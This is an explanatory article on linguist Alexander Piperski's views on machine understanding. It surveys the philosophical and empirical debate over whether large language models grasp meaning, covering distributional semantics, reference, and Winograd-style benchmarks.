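# Alexander Piperski on whether large language models understand meaning

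## Who Piperski is and what he has said about machines and language

Alexander Piperski, born in Moscow in 1989, is a Russian linguist at Stockholm University. He works on Russian grammar and on corpus linguistics, the study of language through large searchable collections of text, and he has long explained linguistics to people outside the field. His topics have included how computers translate, why pronouns are hard for them, and what changes when people are polite to a chatbot. These topics bear on whether a program such as ChatGPT understands what words mean or only handles their form, a question that divides linguists and philosophers.

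No interview, column, podcast or talk has turned up in which Piperski says outright whether ChatGPT understands language. One may exist, since his Stockholm University staff profile, *Alexander Piperski*, mentions talks on YouTube and on PostNauka, a Russian popular-science site. For now, readers have to infer his view mainly from two texts: the slides for a January 2020 lecture, *Заменит ли компьютер лингвистов и переводчиков?* (2020) ("Will the computer replace linguists and translators?"), and a journal article, *Вежливость в коммуникации между человеком и искусственным интеллектом* (2024) ("Politeness in communication between humans and artificial intelligence"). A printed conversation from 2020 also helps a little.

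### Career

Piperski, who has a Serbian father and a Russian mother, wavered between mathematics and languages before choosing German at Moscow State University. He says he didn't lose much by choosing languages, since he uses mathematical methods in linguistics all the time. This account comes from *Беседы о главном* ("Conversations about what matters"), published in 2020 by Школа «Репное», an adult-education school in Voronezh. According to Russian State University for the Humanities' *Dr. Alexander Piperski*, he graduated in 2010, took a joint master's degree from Bremen, Palermo and Porto, and in 2014 defended a dissertation on the history of German strong verbs (verbs like English "sing, sang").

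From 2012 to 2022 he taught in Moscow, at that university and at the Higher School of Economics (HSE). His courses included computational linguistics and computer translation. He now teaches Russian language and linguistics in Stockholm. Since 2008 he has also taught linguistics to school students and organised competitions for them, including the International Linguistics Olympiad. He drew on that background in the 2024 article, where he tested ChatGPT on puzzles from a Russian school contest.

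His best-known book, *Constructing Languages: From Esperanto to Dothraki*, tells the stories of about 30 artificial languages and their makers. His Stockholm profile dates it to 2016, while HSE's *Alexander Piperski Gets Russian Academy of Sciences Medal* (2018) gives 2017. HSE reported that, besides the medal, the book won the humanities category of the Enlightener prize, an award for popular science in Russian. Its theme is that people invent languages to reach a logical ideal, to understand one another better, or for pleasure.

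### What a large language model does

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Maiorov (2025), in *Языковые модели на основе нейронных сетей* ("Language models based on neural networks"), a lecture on text processing, defines it as a probability distribution over sequences of words, P(w1, …, wn). The model can also give the probability of each word given all the words before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. In Maiorov's example, a four-word Russian sentence about a strong draught from a window should get a far higher probability than the same words scrambled. Maiorov also gives the opening "In autumn there is often …", which "rain" completes. To write text, the program selects a likely next word, adds it to the end, and repeats.

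"Large" refers to the size of both the program and its training data. Tikhomirov (2023), in *Большие языковые модели* ("Large language models"), wrote that these models have billions to hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and are trained on trillions of words. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model.

*Большие языковые модели* (Tikhomirov, 2025) gives two further examples: filling the blank in "The first man in space was ___" and choosing between "I ate a fried nail" and "I ate a fried steak". The scrambled window sentence involved only word order, but a good prediction here seems to need a fact about Yuri Gagarin and some idea of what people eat. However, a program could also rank steak above nail because "fried steak" appears in text and "fried nail" hardly ever does. The output is the same either way, so it doesn't show which explanation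 is right.

Linguists describe this as a contrast between form and meaning. Form is the observable side of language: sounds, letters, words and their order. Meaning is what an expression conveys, including what it refers to and what a speaker intends by it. *Creation of neural network models and datasets motivated by linguistic theory*, an HSE project description, makes the sceptical case bluntly. It argues that a language is a relation between forms and meanings, but the training data contain only forms, so language models "substitute understanding by manipulating word forms" and get no closer to understanding as they get bigger.

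This is the project's statement, not Piperski's, although he taught at the same university. It also skips a step. Even if the training data are all form, the conclusion that a model has no meaning follows only if nothing about meaning can be recovered from patterns of form, which is the point in dispute. The usual reason for thinking that some of it might be recoverable is word vectors, lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words occur, which Piperski discussed at some length in his 2020 lecture.

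### Four senses of "understand"

Much of the quarrel over ChatGPT comes from the several senses of the verb "understand". In the least demanding sense, to understand a word is to use it correctly. For example, the Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow". Piperski's slides include one sentence where it appears next to cabbage and another where it appears next to a quiver. A program that translates it as "onion" in the first and "bow" in the second has understood it in this sense. Anyone can check this from the translation alone, without looking inside the program.

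Knowing what *luk* refers to also requires some connection between the word and actual onions, which philosophers call grounding. Stockholm University's *When AI learns to talk*, an interview with the researcher Anna Jon-And, describes experiments from the 1990s in which Luc Steels, in Brussels, had robots and software agents play a "naming game". One agent produced a word and another pointed to an object. A model trained only on text has never had objects to point to.

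Understanding in the third sense means grasping the speaker's intention, which a listener can miss despite knowing every word and its referent. One of Piperski's slides has the question "Вы не знаете, который час?", literally "Don't you know what time it is?" The literal answer is yes or no, but the person asking wants to be told the time.

Conscious comprehension, the experience of following what someone says, comes last. Many readers think John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, which also has a slide in the lecture, is about this experience.

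Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. A perfect translation of *luk* is excellent evidence of correct use, weaker evidence that the system connects the word to actual onions, and almost no evidence of inner experience. People who find it obvious that ChatGPT understands may not disagree about anything with people who find it obvious that it doesn't, because the first group is probably thinking of correct use or intentions and the second of reference or consciousness.

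People who build dialogue systems tend to limit themselves to what they can test. Khomyakov (2020), in *О понимании в искусственном интеллекте* ("On understanding in artificial intelligence"), reduces the topic to three aspects, which do not include consciousness: text that accords with common sense, answers that fit the context and the person's expectations, and a grasp of the person's goals, intentions and meaning.

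Piperski's own use of the word is just as practical. One slide describes an "algorithm for choosing an adequate understanding" of a sentence, which looks up the dictionary definitions of each word and picks the combination of definitions with the most words in common. In the 2024 article, Piperski mentions in passing that rudeness from an AI system can result from a wrong understanding of the context. Computational linguists commonly talk this way. These examples show that he is willing to apply the word to machines in the first sense, and perhaps the third, but they don't amount to a theory of machine minds.

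### The record, in order of date

Piperski worked on the subject well before chatbots became famous. In February 2016 HSE approved an undergraduate course in computational linguistics that he had designed with a colleague (Piperski and Somin, 2016, *Рабочая программа дисциплины «Компьютерная лингвистика»*). In 2019 he published "Statistics of language" in *Kvant*, a mathematics and physics magazine for school students (Math-Net.Ru, *Piperski, Aleksandr Chedovich*).

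Piperski gave the lecture on computers, linguists and translators on 26 January 2020, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. He opens with a Russian paragraph about pandemics for the audience to translate, then shows Google Translate's version, which is quite good. In the next slides, he says that computational linguistics teaches the computer "to work with texts" and needs strictly formal algorithms. He illustrates why natural language is so hard with words that have several meanings, pronouns, and remarks that make sense only to someone who knows how the world works. He then turns to what machines had achieved. The chess program AlphaZero had beaten its rival Stockfish by 64 points to 36, and Google and Yandex had moved to neural translation in 2016 and 2017. He goes on to discuss word vectors and then the Chinese room. A little later, he gives "RESOURCES!" as the answer to what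 computational linguistics needs.

Slides are good evidence of which examples a lecturer chose and in what order, but poor evidence of what he thought of them. A lecturer can present Searle's argument to endorse it, refute it, or prompt debate, and the slides are consistent with all three. The list of difficulties dates from January 2020, so it can't be used to establish what Piperski thinks later programs can do.

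Piperski comes closer to a direct statement in the conversation in the Repnoe school's volume. Alexander Mazalov, a lawyer and a graduate of the school, asked him whether human language has a goal. Piperski thought that people have goals and use language to reach them, but that language has none of its own. Mazalov then asked whether language could exist without people. Piperski saw no sign that other species would use human language soon, but he expected computers to use it more and more. He said that computers increasingly talk like people, and that we are startled to realise we are dealing with a machine. He did not believe at all that language could exist entirely apart from people.

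These are his own words in answer to a direct question, so they deserve more weight than a slide. But the verb is "use", and he describes how computers talk and how they strike us. One could extend his remark about goals to argue that, if language is a tool for human purposes, a chatbot's sentences might serve the purposes of the people who build and use it and none of its own. Piperski does not make that argument, but his answer to a later question leans the same way. When Mazalov imagined a machine with superhuman powers of persuasion, Piperski talked about who would own it. He doubted that any one group could keep it for long, since machine translation had also begun as a military project and later become available to everyone.

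Piperski also made a remark about children in the conversation that bears on grounding. A child has to learn that a dropped cup will shatter and a dropped fork will not, and he suggested that learning to predict this may be no easier than learning to speak. In his view, language is just one of the many abilities a child picks up at that age, alongside knowledge of how objects behave. He did not say what this implies for a program trained only on text.

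The politeness article is the only one of his texts here that deals with ChatGPT itself. He submitted it on 25 April 2024, and the journal *Slovo.ru: Baltic Accent* accepted it in June and published it in its fourth issue of that year. In this short scholarly paper, Piperski aims to get readers thinking about changes in etiquette and does not claim to give final answers. It includes a small experiment with ChatGPT that he asks readers not to take too seriously.

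Piperski comes closest to the question of machine minds when he discusses what people expect from machines. Users may enjoy a rude voice in their navigation app, he writes, but they want a measured rudeness that they have selected in the settings. He says we are "not yet ready" to see AI as a full subject that decides how polite to be based on its feelings. This is an observation about human attitudes in 2024, which people could accept whether or not they think chatbots have feelings. He is equally reserved about the French philosopher Gaspard Koenig, who objects to children saying "please" to a voice assistant because nobody says it to a washing machine. Piperski reports the objection, notes that social habit conflicts with an attempt to draw a symbolic boundary, and moves on to whether politeness gets better answers.

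A blog post that lists Piperski as its author could be mistaken for his own view. It appeared on 28 October 2024 on the blog of Reading Concordances in the 21st Century, a research project he belongs to. (A concordance lists every occurrence of a word in a collection of texts, each with its surrounding words.) The post, *Breaking New Ground with AI-Enhanced Concordance Analysis* (Anthony, 2024), is a guest contribution by Laurence Anthony of Waseda University, and the enthusiasm in it is Anthony's. He uses language-model technology to separate, for instance, the "bank" that holds money from the bank of a river.

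A month later the same blog published a much less enthusiastic piece, *Concordance analysis is still something that humans do best* (Brookes, 2024). Gavin Brookes and two colleagues had given ChatGPT 106 newspaper lines containing the word "homosexuals" and asked which ones linked homosexuality to Islam. Human analysts had found eight. ChatGPT returned seven, none of which the analysts had picked, including one about the length of index fingers. It also changed the wording of some lines. The version of ChatGPT that Brookes tested is long out of date, and nothing on record shows which of the two guests Piperski agrees with.

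## How much meaning can be learned from the company words keep

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, which Gengnagel, Jannidis and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Glossary*, state as "words that occur in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings". They trace it to the American linguist Zellig Harris. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, retell an example of his from 1954. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. A linguist could conclude that "oculist" means much the same as "eye-doctor" and is only a little like "lawyer" in meaning. But knowing that two words are close in meaning doesn't tell anyone what an eye-doctor is.

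Piperski's slides use the more famous version, from the British linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". The sentence appears on a slide about word vectors, just after a reminder that an artificial neural network works with numbers, so words have to become numbers too. Computational linguists often quote it, but Brunila and LaViolette complain that few of them engage with what Firth meant. He thought the surrounding words gave only one of several kinds of meaning. He also insisted on the "context of situation", which includes the people and objects present when someone speaks. Harris, by contrast, wanted to describe language without reference to anything outside it. Firth would probably have thought that a program trained only on text was missing most of a word's context.

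### From five quotations to a list of numbers

Piperski illustrates Firth's sentence with *kashne*, a Russian word for a neck scarf, and five quotations that contain it. In the first, a speaker guesses at an outfit of a black leather coat, a light-grey cap and, inevitably, some kind of kashne. In the second, a man has an old striped kashne wound round his neck on a stuffy night, for no reason the narrator can see. In the third, a man hangs a short, damp towel round his neck like a kashne. In the fourth, an offended visitor winds a kashne round his throat, jams on his cap and leaves an editorial office. In the fifth, a man walks down the street in an open winter coat with a bright checked kashne dangling from his neck.

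A reader who has never seen the word can now work out a good deal about it. Four of the five quotations mention a neck or throat. The thing winds and dangles, so it must be long and soft. It comes in stripes and checks, so it is probably cloth, and the narrator's surprise at seeing it on a stuffy night suggests that people wear it for warmth. But this reader already knows what necks, towels and stuffy nights are. A program starts without that knowledge and can only count the words in the quotations.

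In the simplest method, the programmer chooses some context words, and the program goes through a large collection of text, counting how often each of them occurs near *kashne*. Those counts, in a fixed order, are the word's vector. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | near "neck" | near "coat" | near "soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| kashne | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| scarf | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| onion | 0 | 3 | 40 |

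To compare two vectors, the program usually computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For *kashne* and "scarf" this gives (4×40 + 2×30 + 0×0) / (√20 × 50), or about 0.98. For *kashne* and "onion" it gives 6 / (√20 × √1609), or about 0.03. Because counts are never negative, the result ranges from 0 (no shared contexts) to 1 (the same contexts in the same proportions).

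Dividing by the lengths matters because "scarf" is a common word and *kashne* a rare one. If the program measured the plain distance between the points instead, *kashne* would be closer to "onion" (about 40) than to "scarf" (about 46).

Researchers still have to decide how near counts as "near", how many context words to use, and whether to treat forms of a word with different endings as the same word. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes these as settings that researchers adjust by trial and error. He also describes the next step, a 2013 method called Word2vec, which trains a small neural network to predict missing words and then uses some of the network's internal numbers as word vectors. These vectors were shorter than the ones based on counts and did better on tests of similarity in meaning.

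One of Piperski's slides shows a whole vector for "cat", a list of 100 numbers beginning −0.035, 0.191, 0.027. Many are negative, so they can't be raw counts, and the slide doesn't label any of them "furry" or "animal". Their information about meaning lies in the vector's position relative to others. In the best-known example, the step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", though nobody had marked the training text for gender.

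### Choosing a sense by counting words

The lecture's algorithm for choosing between a word's senses also works on form alone. It favours the dictionary definitions that have the most words in common. Piperski applies it to "Mother bought *luk* and cabbage", where *luk* can mean "onion" or "bow". The dictionary defines the onion as a garden plant of the lily family, or its edible leaves or bulbs, and the bow as a hand weapon for shooting arrows, made of a springy rod bent into an arc by a string. It defines cabbage as a garden plant of the cruciferous family whose leaves curl into a head and serve as food.

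Onion and cabbage share four words: "garden", "plant", "family" and "leaves". Bow and cabbage share none if the program ignores little words such as "into", so it picks the onion.

The dictionary also lists "cabbage" as slang for money. Since it defines "buy" as "acquire for money", a reading in which Mother comes home with a bow and some cash gets a point. A naive program would give it a second point because "usually" happens to appear in the definitions of both "mother" and the bow. This reading still loses, two points to four, but the margin depends on how a lexicographer worded the definitions.

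The program works without any knowledge of onions. If someone replaced every word in the dictionary with a code number, always using the same number for the same word, the program would pick the same entry. Piperski introduces the rule as a "law of semantic agreement", by which components of meaning recur across the words of a sentence. The program applies this law about meaning by counting words. This works because the people who wrote the dictionary knew about onions and cabbages, and described both as garden plants with leaves.

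### Vectors that change with the sentence

A Word2vec vector is the same wherever the word occurs, so *luk* would get a single list of numbers that mixes its kitchen and archery contexts. Today's language models avoid this by using a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The transformer predates Piperski's lecture, but the vector he shows for "cat" is the older, fixed kind.

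A transformer also starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word. It then scores how relevant each surrounding word is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and replaces the word's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors in the sentence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each vector has two entries, one for food and one for weapons. *Luk* starts at (5, 5), cabbage is (9, 1) and quiver is (1, 9). If the model gives equal weight to *luk* and its neighbour, *luk* becomes (7, 3) beside cabbage and (3, 7) beside quiver. Real models use far longer vectors whose entries have no such labels, learn how to set the weights during training, and repeat the step through many layers.

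The new vectors separate a word's senses. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) cites a 2019 study of BERT, an early transformer, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed a different cluster for each sense. This is a large advance on counting words in a dictionary, but as Grindrod points out, the context that reshapes each vector still consists entirely of other words.

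### The argument that form is not enough

The best-known version of the HSE project's argument, that a program cannot get meaning from form alone, comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to get across.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
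3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things from data that contain only one of them.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller say that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" means that we can know this before running any experiment, so a critic has to find fault with a premise rather than cite a high test score.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. Its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut from a set of objects. Stevan Harnad had made a similar point in 1990: someone who looks up words in a dictionary of an unknown language finds only more words they don't understand. In John Searle's related Chinese room thought experiment, a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions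 in it by following rules for manipulating symbols.

The second premise fits today's chatbots less well than it fitted the models of 2020. *Climbing towards NLU* targets any system trained only to predict strings. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that companies now train chatbots further on answers that people have ranked for qualities such as honesty. Millière has argued elsewhere, with Dimitri Coelho Mollo, that this training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor step could determine whether a model's words have meaning, since models wrote impressive text before it. Grindrod is right about the models' earlier performance, but a small step could still affect what their words are about.

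The third premise is weaker than it looks. Scientists often learn about things that are missing from their data. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced the movement. Human concepts produced the text, so text may hold traces of them. They cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, that is, which colours are close to which. In another, models needed only a few examples to match their words to the things they refer to. The octopus might likewise need to see only a few objects before it found the coconut, though it would still need to see those few.

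### Meaning as relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill also deny that meaning depends on reference in the way the octopus story assumes. "Justice" refers to no object, and a perpetual motion machine can't exist, yet both expressions mean something. Their best example is the postage stamp, which people would still recognise as a stamp if it were made of clear glass, larger than a house, or only available online. Something is a stamp because of how it relates to other concepts. You pay for it, and it gets a letter delivered. When credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. A model that has learned how "stamp", "letter", "payment" and "delivery" are related has therefore learned part of what "stamp" means.

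This is a good reply to the claim that models capture nothing of meaning, but it doesn't fully answer the first premise, which is about what a speaker intends. Piantadosi and Hill treat intention separately, and suggest that a model's internal states lie behind its words in roughly the way a person's do.

A pattern of relations also can't by itself determine what it is about, because the same pattern can fit different things. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) illustrates this with the word "and". Its logical rule is that "A and B" is true only when A is true and B is true. An electrical switch that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high has the same structure, but it relates voltages rather than truth values.

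Hattiangadi and Schoubye then imagine a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its speakers had written text with the same statistics, a model would have learned the same thing from it. This is true, but the example assumes that such different meanings could produce the same statistics. People who used "onion" to mean a bow would not write so much about frying it. The statistics of real text depend on what people use their words for, and this gives a model something to learn from.

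### Whether a model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model has never seen an onion, but argue that this doesn't settle whether its word "onion" refers to onions. They draw on externalism, the view in philosophy of language that what a word refers to depends on how speakers have used it over time, not just on what is in the speaker's head.

Suppose Luke first learns of the mathematician Peano from a single sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and texts it to a friend. The message is false because Gödel proved this, not Peano. But it can be false for that reason only if Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though Luke knows nothing true of any substance about him. Similarly, many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". If someone who had learned *kashne* only from Piperski's five quotations asked for one in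 a shop, they would be asking for a scarf.

If that is how reference works, a model's lack of experience is no special obstacle. Its training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and the model may inherit those connections much as Luke did. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. They say the answer depends on whether a model counts as part of the community that uses the word. They also discuss only whether the words refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

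The main objection is that borrowing a word requires an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to my pet aardvark, I have not borrowed the name's original reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions and that their output is therefore meaningless, however useful it may be. Readers supply the meaning, as they might if an ant accidentally left a trail in the sand in the shape of a sentence.

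They argue mainly from ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. They think most people would judge her statement false, and they conclude that the meaning of her "bat" must come from what she intended. A model, they argue, encodes "bat" in the same vector for both meanings, so nothing inside it could determine which one is meant. This last step is wrong about transformers, because only the vector a model starts with is the same for both. The later vectors differ between the animal and the cricket bat, just as they differ between the onion and the bow.

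They also argue that a model breaks text into pieces that need not match units of meaning and is trained to predict the next piece, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the task that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They also report two responses to Kripke's condition. One is that a model's design, which makes it continue using words as its training text does, can take the place of the intention. The other is that borrowing a word never required an intention, since children do it by repetition.

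How much of the objection remains depends on what an intention is. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is a link between an inner representation and what the speaker goes on to say, and it doesn't have to be a conscious plan. A vector that distinguishes onions from bows and leads the model to write "onion" looks like a candidate. They would answer that the vector represents only patterns among pieces of text, not onions, which brings the argument back to the original question of grounding.

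### A test on Russian dictionary definitions

If models learn meaning from the company words keep, they should do worse with words that have appeared in few contexts. Pestova and Shulginov (2026) tested something close to this in *How AI Describes Nirvana* by asking five models to write Russian dictionary entries for ten words. Five were Buddhist terms that Russian has absorbed to varying degrees: *karma*, *nirvana*, *retreat*, *sangha* (the community of monks or believers) and *dharma*. The other five were AI-related words too new for dictionaries: "vibe coding", "prompt injection", "neuroslop", "temperature" in its technical sense, and *iishka*, a slang word formed from "ИИ", the Russian abbreviation for AI.

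The models received detailed instructions based on those for academic dictionaries, along with a sample entry for each group. They had to supply style labels, a definition and examples of use, and to say whether the word belonged in an academic dictionary. Two experts independently marked each answer 0, 1 or 2. They agreed closely on the definitions (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The scores for definitions, apparently rescaled so that 1 is the maximum, were:

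| Model | New AI words | Buddhist words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| YandexGPT-5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| T-pro-it-2.0 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| GigaChat-2-Max | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Every model did better on the Buddhist words than on the new ones. For the new words, several relied on the sound or the parts of the word. GigaChat defined *iishka* as a disparaging name for a female cat, T-pro as a little gut (*kishka*), YandexGPT as a little toy (*igrushka*) and DeepSeek as a pet form of Ivan. DeepSeek also defined "neuroslop" as saliva connected with the nervous system. All the models also invented quotations.

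The results fit the distributional hypothesis, but ten words is a small sample, and the two groups differ in more than age, since several of the new words are slang. Pestova and Shulginov attribute the errors to a basic mismatch between the statistical nature of language models and tasks that need linguistic analysis. This doesn't explain why GPT-5 scored four times as high as GigaChat on the new words, since both models are statistical. They also suggest, more plausibly, that GPT-5 may have benefited from its English training data, because Russian borrows many of these words from English. GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the study appeared.

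The test also measured what the models had already learned, not how well they could learn a new word from context. The instructions, as Pestova and Shulginov describe them, included no sentences containing *iishka*, whereas Piperski gives his audience five containing *kashne*. Without those sentences, a Russian speaker who had never met *kashne* might have guessed from the sound too, and connected it with *kasha* (porridge).

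## What understanding a sentence requires beyond its words

Even a program that had learned everything contexts can teach about words would still encounter ambiguous sentences. People usually pick the right reading without noticing the others, by using knowledge that the sentence doesn't contain. Piperski's 2020 lecture includes good examples of such sentences.

### Seven eyes and flying fruit

*Ya videl ikh sem'yu svoimi glazami* normally means "I saw their family with my own eyes". But *sem'yu* is also a form of the Russian word for "seven", and *ikh* can mean "them" as well as "their", so the sentence could also mean "I saw them with my seven eyes". Both readings are grammatical. Hearers reject the second because they know that people have two eyes, a fact people don't normally mention.

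The English version on Piperski's slide uses the reading with the family and the normal number of eyes, but this doesn't show that the translation program knew how many eyes people have. "With my own eyes" is a stock phrase in both Russian and English, and a program that had processed it thousands of times might produce it for that reason alone. A better test would have a seven-eyed monster say the sentence in a children's story, where a human translator would at least hesitate between the two readings.

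The lecture also pairs "Time flies like an arrow" with "Fruit flies like a banana". The first sentence is about time flying, and the second is about insects that enjoy bananas. The slide translates the second sentence as *Fruktovye mukhi kak banany*, "Fruit flies are like bananas". The translator, presumably a program, correctly treated "fruit flies" as insects but still took "like" as a comparison. Choosing the right meaning requires knowing that flies are fond of fruit and don't look like it.

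### Who "he" is

In one of Piperski's Russian examples, Petya puts a book on the table. The next sentence is either "He was very tired and decided to have some tea" or "It was made of mahogany". Russian uses the same pronoun, *on*, in both, because the word for "table" is masculine. *On* can't refer to the book, which is feminine, but grammatically it could refer to either Petya or the table. To choose between "he" and "it" in English, one has to know that people get tired and furniture is made of wood.

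Winograd schemas create the same problem in English. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", "it" refers to the suitcase. If "large" replaces "small", "it" refers to the trophy, because a thing has to be smaller than its container. In the lecture's other pair, a man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak, or because he was so heavy. "He" is the father in the first version and the son in the second, since lifting depends on the lifter's strength and the other person's weight. The pairs are cleverly designed, because a program that always chooses the nearer noun gets exactly one of the two sentences in each pair right.

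The football report that Piperski uses as an example requires more specialised knowledge. It refers to the Moscow club Spartak by name and then as "Dmitri Alenichev's charges", "the red-and-whites", "the hosts of the Otkrytie Arena" and "the Spartak players". It calls another club, Zenit, "the Petersburgers". It says that Zenit's draw gave Spartak a chance to catch up with them on points. A reader who knows that a win brings three points and a draw one can work out that Zenit had been two points ahead. Piperski's next slide shows the league table after the previous round, which gives the facts the journalist assumed readers knew.

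### An exam as a refusal

If someone asks "Will you come to the club with me tonight?" and the answer is "I have an exam tomorrow morning", almost everyone would hear a refusal, although the reply doesn't contain the word "no". Linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it. To understand it, the hearer needs to know that clubs stay open late and that tired people do badly in exams. The hearer also needs to assume that the speaker is trying to answer the question, since otherwise the reply would only be information about an exam. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) uses a very similar example, "I have a lot of work to do", to explain why chatbots need to handle implicatures.

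A speaker can also easily withdraw an implicature. If they add "but it's an easy one, so let's go", they are no longer refusing, although the exam is still tomorrow morning. So a program can't just store "exam" as another way to say no.

### Forgetting and suspecting

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Piperski gives the old joke question "Have you stopped drinking cognac in the mornings?", to which both "yes" and "no" admit to some past drinking. He then gives a series of sentences about Petya and Vasya, without stating what follows from each. The likeliest readings of some of them are:

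| Sentence | Is Vasya looking for a new job? |
|---|---|
| Petya forgot that Vasya was looking for a new job. | Yes |
| Petya suspected that Vasya was looking for a new job. | Possibly |
| Petya didn't suspect that Vasya was looking for a new job. | Probably |
| For some unaccountable reason, Petya suspected that Vasya was looking for a new job. | Probably not |
| If Petya had suspected that Vasya was looking for a new job, he would have behaved differently. | Probably |

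"Petya forgot that Vasya is looking for a job" implies that Vasya is looking, and so does the same sentence with "didn't forget". "Suspected" leaves this open, but "didn't suspect" makes it more likely that Vasya is looking. To understand these sentences, a hearer has to know what each verb implies about the clause after it and judge how strongly the speaker is committed to that clause being true. Piperski notes on the slide that such implications can vary in strength.

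### Where Winograd schemas stand now

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas as a test of common sense in 2011. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019 several systems with extra training on such problems scored above 90%. So machines could already solve most of the English schemas when Piperski presented the example of the trophy and the suitcase. Progress in Russian took longer. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) found that the best models scored 0.669 on a Russian version, exactly the score for always giving the more common answer.

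*MERA* (2024) describes a later Russian version with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, on which this trick scores only 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human score on this version in April 2026, according to MERA's *Claude-Opus-4.6* (2026). It also beat people on RCB, a test from *RussianSuperGLUE* by Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues (2020). RCB covers what follows from a clause under a negation, a question, a modal verb or an "if", much like the sentences about Petya and Vasya. But GigaChat-3.1-Ultra, a recent Russian model, scored only 0.662 on the schemas, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). In September 2026 MERA launched a redesigned set of tests because the best models had reached or passed the human score on several of the old ones.

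In English, researchers now mostly use WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems written by crowd workers. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) report in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7% on the WinoGrande test set, compared with 94% for people. That is about as high as the test can measure, because the team found that 89 of its 1,767 problems were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

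### Understanding or familiarity

Models could score highly because they have seen the test before. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) report in *WinoWhat* that more than half of the original schemas appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. They reworded 100 of the schemas so that the answer came at the end of the sentence, and the score of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, fell from 0.88 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Memorisation may not fully explain this drop, because the same model's score also fell from 0.79 to 0.70 on 100 WinoGrande problems whose answers have never been public.

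Gevers and colleagues also changed how they scored the answers. They measured the probability the model assigned to the words after the blank for the original sentences, but to the answer itself for the reworded ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change in scoring, and the models were old in any case.

The Estonian results are better evidence about recent models. Ojastu and colleagues had the problems translated by hand, so a model could not have memorised the sentences in that form, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 93.7%. It might have recognised some of the English originals, but their answers weren't public either. The translators also had to avoid revealing the answers through grammar. In one problem, a girl eats fewer beans than meat because "the ___ made her full". A literal Estonian translation has a singular verb, which fits "meat" but not "beans", so a program could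 solve the problem by grammar alone.

Accidental clues of this kind have misled researchers before. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT, an early transformer, performed nearly as well as humans. Other researchers later found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

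Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, similarly finds that language models do well on standard pronoun tests but often make mistakes when the context changes slightly. For example, if Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, "he" in "he had less time to get ready for school" should still refer to Robert when "my friend" replaces his name. In an experiment, Porada also found that older models could rate a person breathing as very plausible but not a dentist breathing.

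But small changes in wording can lead people to make mistakes too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on everyday problems about cause and effect, such as whether soup gets colder, using versions that differed by a single word. Both did well on some versions and badly on others that seemed to need the same knowledge. People also tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a problem again, so carelessness can't explain all of them. If this kind of inconsistency proved a lack of understanding, it would follow that many people don't understand everyday events like soup cooling.

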